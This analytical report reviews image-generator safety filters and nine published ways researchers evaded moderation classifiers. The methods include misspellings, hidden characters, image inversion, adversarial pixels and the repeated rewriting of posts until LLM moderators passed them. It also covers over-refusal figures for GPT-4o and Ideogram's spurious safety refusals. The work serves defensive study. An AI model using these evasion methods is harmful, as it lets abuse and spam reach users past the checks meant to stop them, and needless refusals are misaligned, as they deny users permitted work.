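Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the card for the downloadable version, is far more informative than anything that accompanied Stable Diffusion's filter in 2022. According to the card, the software includes filters that check both the request and the finished picture for NSFW content and material that infringes intellectual property. Besides adding these filters, the company removed several categories of NSFW images from the training data and fine-tuned the model to suppress certain concepts. The card also gives an email address for safety reports, one of the things Rando and colleagues had asked for.

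Black Forest Labs tries to use its licence to keep images filtered when people run the model on their own computers. The licence requires anyone who uses the model to keep the filters or review the pictures by hand, and the company may contact known users at random to check that they do. This could work with businesses the company can identify, but it is unlikely to reach people generating pictures privately, because the company has no practical way to check on them.

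The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which records the openness of AI models, found a model card for FLUX.2 but no research paper, training code or description of the training data. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* tells users of a smaller model in the same family to set up their own content filtering.

According to Ideogram's *Safety*, its software sends every request, and then every finished picture, to moderation APIs run by the company Hive. The classifiers are on Hive's servers, so nobody can extract a list of concepts from the downloaded files. However, people who run the model at home must send their requests and pictures to another company, which some of them chose a local model to avoid. Running the model without these checks "is not a supported deployment configuration", and anyone who hosts it for others is responsible for keeping equivalent filters. As with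 FLUX.2, these rules don't physically stop anyone from running the model unfiltered.

Ideogram 4.0 has another safeguard in the model's own weights. ComfyUI, the maker of a popular program for running image models, told its users that it could not adjust or disable this one. A safeguard in the weights is harder to remove than a separate program that runs afterwards, but it isn't permanent, because people can fine-tune the model on their own data.

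It also produced a new round of puzzling refusals. A user called shivshankar, in *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*, complained that the model had refused to generate an innocent picture. Ideogram's representative replied that the safety filter did not cause most such refusals. Requests were supposed to be in a structured format, and the model broke down when it received a short ordinary sentence. Other users confirmed that the refusals stopped once they used the format. If that explanation is right, the model was displaying a safety message for an ordinary malfunction, and users could not tell the difference.

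Some hosted services give more detail about a refusal. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, developers using Google's Imagen models can choose how strict the filtering is and ask for a code when a filter blocks something.

Published error rates would be even more useful, but neither Black Forest Labs' card nor Ideogram's safety page gives any for its filters. OpenAI (2025) published rates for GPT-4o's image generator, which it tested on thousands of artificial conversations. With filters on requests and pictures, the system avoided unsafe results in 96.9% of cases and needless refusals in 89.9%. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first figure rose to 97.5% and the second fell to 83.0%, so unsafe results decreased by 0.6 percentage points and needless refusals increased by 6.9. OpenAI was testing its own product on conversations it generated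 itself, but the figures let readers judge whether the added safety justified the additional needless refusals.

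## Why moderation classifiers stayed easy to evade

Between 2017 and 2026, researchers got harmful content past moderation classifiers in at least nine ways. The classifiers improved a great deal in that time, so the age of the early models can't fully explain why evasion kept working.

### The nine cases compared

| Change and year | Target | Access | Check that people still recognise the harm | Result | Known repair |
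|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, 2017 | Perspective | black-box | none | average score of nine phrases fell from 85% to 14% | spelling correction, retraining |
| Missing spaces and "love", 2018 | seven research detectors, Perspective | models and training data for the seven, black-box for Perspective | none | Perspective's average fell from 0.94 to 0.34 | ignoring spaces, for character models |
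| Automated word edits (TextBugger), 2018 | Perspective and four others | black-box | 297 online workers | 60.1% success against Perspective | spell checker, which cut this to 35.6% |
| Hidden and look-alike characters, 2021 | Perspective, IBM's classifier | black-box | none with readers | IBM's performance fell by up to 75% | cleaning the text first |
| Implicit hate in ordinary words, 2024 | five commercial services | black-box | labels from existing datasets | services missed 22% to 55% of hateful posts in one dataset | more context, untested on these services |
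| Rewriting after each verdict, 2026 | seven large language models | black-box, with reasons | a model's ratings, plus people for 438 rewrites | 80.3% passed and stayed readable | none demonstrated |
| Simple image edits, 2026 | OpenAI, Amazon, Google | black-box | a similarity formula for some edits | inversion changed 44% of Amazon's unsafe verdicts | undoing the edit, where possible |
| Calculated pixel changes, 2024 | downloadable NSFW classifiers | white-box | a limit on each pixel's change | the best attack changed over 99% of verdicts | adversarial training, in part |
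| Harmless surroundings, 2022 | Stable Diffusion's filter | code and embeddings public | no formal test | about half of one request's images passed | checking parts of the picture, untested |

The results can't be ranked because some measure how far a score fell and others measure the share of items that passed. Nobody had altered the implicit hate texts to fool the services, so those texts weren't an attack.

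The cases are also all successful evasions, and researchers who fail to fool a classifier have less to publish. The cases therefore show how classifiers fail, but they are poor evidence of how many are easy to evade.

### Reliance on surface cues

A classifier relies on surface cues if it responds to spellings, words or textures that often accompany harm and misses the same harm without them. This reliance explains well why the four attacks on spelling, spacing and encoding worked. They left the insult readable but removed the string that the model had learned to recognise. Calculated pixel changes also fit this explanation, since they change the score by altering patterns that mean nothing to a viewer.

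Greyscale fits this explanation less well, because removing colour, an obvious cue to nudity, changed fewer than 5% of verdicts on pornography at each of the three commercial services. Coded language is a clearer exception, because the information that reveals the hostility may not be in the text.

Large language models are a harder test of evasion because they can interpret puns and metaphors. The seven models Jian and colleagues tested caught every original post in two groups, one promoting gambling platforms and the other steering readers to social media accounts. After rewriting, 85.7% of the gambling posts and 94.2% of the social media posts passed. The models evidently still relied on wording to recognize a message. Some rewrites may also have made the harmful intent vaguer, leaving the models less evidence of it.

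### Human tolerance of distortion

Attackers have many ways to change an item without losing the audience, because people can still understand a misspelled insult, a sentence without spaces or a photographic negative. TextBugger provides the best evidence, as readers labelled its altered texts correctly almost as often as the originals. The explanation is plausible for misspellings, missing spaces and image edits, but the researchers who studied those changes ran no proper test with people.

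Tolerance has limits, which may be why abuse was the hardest category for Jian and colleagues' attacker to disguise.

People's tolerance for distorted content gives attackers room to alter it, but doesn't explain why classifiers fail on the altered versions. Several evasions don't depend on that tolerance. Readers can't see a hidden character, viewers rarely notice a tiny pixel change, a coded phrase contains no distortion, and extra scenery in a generated picture leaves the explicit part intact.

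### Feedback from repeated queries

An attacker who sees a classifier's verdicts can discard failures and build on successes. The rewriting experiment supports this explanation most directly, because the share of posts that got past the seven models more than doubled over twelve rounds of feedback. TextBugger also depended on the classifier's scores.

The experiment had no comparison with twelve rounds of rewriting without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from rewriting alone. About half of the finished rewrites also evaded models that had played no part in producing them, so a site could not have stopped those by hiding its verdicts.

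Other attacks used no feedback. In 2018, Gröndahl's team removed spaces and added the word "love" by a fixed rule. Alecci and colleagues inverted each image once, regardless of the service's output for the previous one. Feedback makes evasion more efficient, especially against strong models, but simple attacks can work without it.

### The cost of false positives

A site could catch more disguised abuse by lowering its threshold, at the price of more false positives.

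Suppose a site receives a million comments, of which 1%, or 10,000, are toxic. It can choose between two settings:

| | Milder setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic comments caught | 90% | 95% |
| Share of harmless comments flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Wrong flags | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 24% |
| Time to review all flags, at ten seconds each | 52.5 hours | 108.9 hours |

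The stricter setting catches 500 more toxic comments but wrongly flags 19,800 more harmless ones, or about 40 for each extra catch. If 200 of those 500 were deliberate evasions, a site that made the change only to stop evasion would wrongly flag 99 harmless comments for each evasion it caught. The stricter setting applies to everybody's comments, even though the attacker alters only a few.

This result occurs because toxic comments are rare. If 20% of the million comments were toxic, the same change would catch 10,000 more and wrongly flag 16,000 more, or 1.6 wrong flags for each extra catch. A small forum under a coordinated attack might therefore reasonably use the stricter setting for a day, then return to the milder one.

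Large platforms worry about these mistakes. In January 2025, Meta said it would rely less on automated scanning for all kinds of violation because the scanning had caused "too many mistakes", according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, gives an earlier example from Meta's own figures. The company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but more than twice as many succeeded.

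Of the nine cases, the audit of commercial services fits this explanation well, since Google's low miss rates came with the most false alarms. The language models in the rewriting experiment were instructed to let doubtful posts through for the sake of ordinary users. Stable Diffusion's filter fits poorly, since it blocked harmless pictures and still let explicit ones through.

Hidden characters are the clearest case where fear of false positives is a weak excuse for inaction, because removing them from English text rarely does any harm. For the simple image edits, nobody knows how many false positives a defense would cause, because Alecci and colleagues tested only images that the services had already flagged.

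### Error rates that platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, which the Commission introduced so that outsiders could compare platforms. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first of these reports, which cover the second half of 2025.

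The platforms calculated the figures in the next table themselves. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of violations found. The last column is derived from the other three and does not appear in the reports.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
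| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly three-quarters |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

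High accuracy means little when violations are rare. In the invented example, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. YouTube's figures for users' content, taken literally, imply a filter almost like that one, which would catch only 16 of the about 10,800 violations in a million items. But YouTube also reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative in the same half-year, so it more likely defined recall in an unusual way.

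The last column is a check on what the platforms counted. If a platform used one set of items and the usual definitions, then:

share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The second bracketed term is the number of mistakes, both misses and wrong flags, per rule-breaking item. For TikTok the formula gives 0.082 ÷ (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. It is implausible that 96% of TikTok videos break its rules, so the company must have measured its systems mainly on content it had already found to break them, or combined figures from different sets. Snapchat cannot have calculated its three figures from one set, because no share of rule-breaking items could produce them.

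TikTok's recall figure probably comes from its claim, reported by Social Media Today, that automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review. The two percentages are identical. If they are the same measurement, TikTok's "recall" is the share of known violations that software handled, so a disguised video that nobody noticed would not lower it.

Facebook's much worse figure of 52% may be the more realistic one, because the low implied share of violations suggests that Facebook measured something closer to ordinary traffic. Comparisons over time are as unreliable as those between platforms. TikTok (2025) announced 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, and the later 91.8% may reflect a new counting method rather than worse moderation.

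None of these figures separates deliberate evasion from ordinary error. The template calls for results for each official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. The template does not call for information on how the systems handle altered content.

The DSA's public database also omits posts that get past moderation, because it records only moderation actions. The eight platforms sent it 630 million statements of reasons for the half-year, each explaining one such action.

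Appeals can't provide the missing data either. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through their internal systems since the DSA took effect. Davy warns against treating reversals as an error rate, because some people and groups are more willing to appeal than others. Appeals are even less useful for measuring evasion, since someone whose disguised abuse stays online has nothing to appeal.

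Platforms could measure evasion better by having people review a random sample of everything published, including posts the classifier passed. They could also alter known violations themselves and record how many the classifier still flags. The second test is more practical because deliberate evasion may be so rare in ordinary traffic that a random sample would need to be very large.

### Repairs that cover only known cases

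Many repairs have worked against one attack and failed against the next. By 2018, Perspective gave high scores to most of the misspelled phrases from 2017, but removing spaces from the same comments lowered the scores again. A table that converts 47 look-alike characters back to ordinary ones misses any character not on the list. The adversarially trained version of CLIP withstood small pixel changes, but its makers did not test it on NSFW images with inverted colours.

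Jigsaw's byte-based model is evidence against this explanation, because it handled altered spelling better than its rivals before any training on such text. Removing invisible characters also protects against every attack that uses them, whichever word the attacker disguises.

In other cases this explanation is too favorable to providers, because they did not fix even the known weakness. Perspective still misjudged negated insults years after the 2017 study. Researchers showed in 2019 that noise could fool commercial image services, and it still fooled them in 2026. Providers rarely explain such delays, so it isn't clear whether they found the fix too costly or gave it low priority.

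A defender can try to stay ahead of attackers by paying people to invent new attacks first. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) did this for offensive language over three rounds of 1,000 examples each, retraining the model after every round. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to hate speech on a larger scale.

Researchers trained a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators tried to fool it by writing hateful texts it might miss or harmless ones it might flag, and they saw its classification of each text immediately. Other annotators checked the labels. The researchers then retrained the model and gave the annotators the new version to attack. Four rounds produced 41,255 texts.

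From the second round on, half of the texts were existing ones with small edits that reversed the correct label. For example, an annotator might negate an attack on a group or redirect it at the local council. These edits were meant to stop the model from learning that a group's name alone signals hate.

| Round | Texts that fooled the current model | That model's F1 on test texts from round 4 |
|---|---|---|
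| 1 | 54.7% | 0.609 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 0.609 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 0.748 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 0.760 |

After one round of retraining, the model did no better on the later, harder texts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless HateCheck sentences. Further rounds corrected this, and the last model classified 95% of HateCheck correctly, compared with 60% for the original model and 77% for Perspective.

The fall from 54.7% to 34.3% is hard to interpret. From round 2 onwards, the model was harder to fool because annotators got no live feedback while writing the small changes, but annotators also became more skilled at fooling it. The HateCheck result has a weakness too, because the researchers had given annotators a list of known model failings much like those HateCheck tests. Even so, about 28% of the texts fooled the last model. Over all the rounds that recorded the type of hate, subtle hostility fooled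 the models 46.4% of the time and threats only 18.2%.

Later work suggests that four rounds may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a different task, deciding whether one text follows from another. A model trained on ordinary examples did better for the first four rounds than one trained on examples written to fool its successive versions, but by the twentieth round the second model made 26% fewer errors.

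That test used only ten source paragraphs and questions not designed to fool a model. It supports repeated retraining as a way to build a better classifier in general, but it provides little evidence of how well a moderation classifier would resist the next attacker.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) built a German hate speech dataset of 10,996 texts over four rounds. Rounds of texts that annotators wrote by hand helped the classifier most, but mixing several ways of finding difficult texts gave more consistent gains. This fits the idea that a model trained on one kind of attack learns mainly about that kind.

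The method is also expensive. Vidgen and colleagues employed their annotators for four months, with experts supervising them, and the slang they collected will become outdated.

### What each defence can repair

Normalisation, retraining and stronger models have different strengths:

| Kind of change | Normalisation | Retraining | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | repairs many, with some wrong corrections | works well on similar misspellings | much better than older classifiers |
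| Hidden and look-alike characters | removes hidden ones, needs a list for look-alikes | helps if the training text keeps the altered characters | mixed, depending on how the model splits text |
| Missing spaces | simple for character models | fails for word-based models | good in English, less consistent elsewhere |
| Added friendly words | nothing to restore | worked for most of the detectors tested | weak when toxic words are scattered through a review |
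| Coded or implicit hostility | nothing to restore | helps with examples of the same kind | better at interpretation, but can't supply missing context |
| Rewriting after each verdict | little to restore | ordinary posts barely helped, rewrites untested | 73% to 89% still succeeded |
| Simple image edits | can undo inversion, not heavy noise | little evidence for commercial services | not enough on their own |
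| Calculated pixel changes | little evidence | substantial gain, within the trained limit | uncertain, as the attacks on them were weak |

Normalisation is the best first step where software can recover the original exactly. It usually costs little and leaves the classifier alone.

Retraining can teach a model to ignore friendly words added to a toxic comment or to tolerate small pixel changes in an image, which no program that cleans the input can do. But the model needs new examples as attackers change their methods.

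Stronger models have made the crude misspellings of 2017 much less useful, but they also let attackers keep generating new versions of a message after each rejection. Replacing the classifier is therefore more worthwhile for a site that mainly faces casual abuse than for one that faces organised advertisers.

Human reviewers can correct nearly every failure in the table, with coded language as the main exception. But review often comes too late for content that a classifier has passed. The posts in the rewriting experiment had already reached their audience by the time users reported them.

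Some platforms are also relying less on human reviewers. Drecksler (2026), in the newsletter *Shopifreaks*, reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that software alone made 94.1% of its removals. According to eMarketer, Meta now uses large language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is confident they break no rules. A disguised post that such a model misclassified as harmless would leave the queue before a person could check it.
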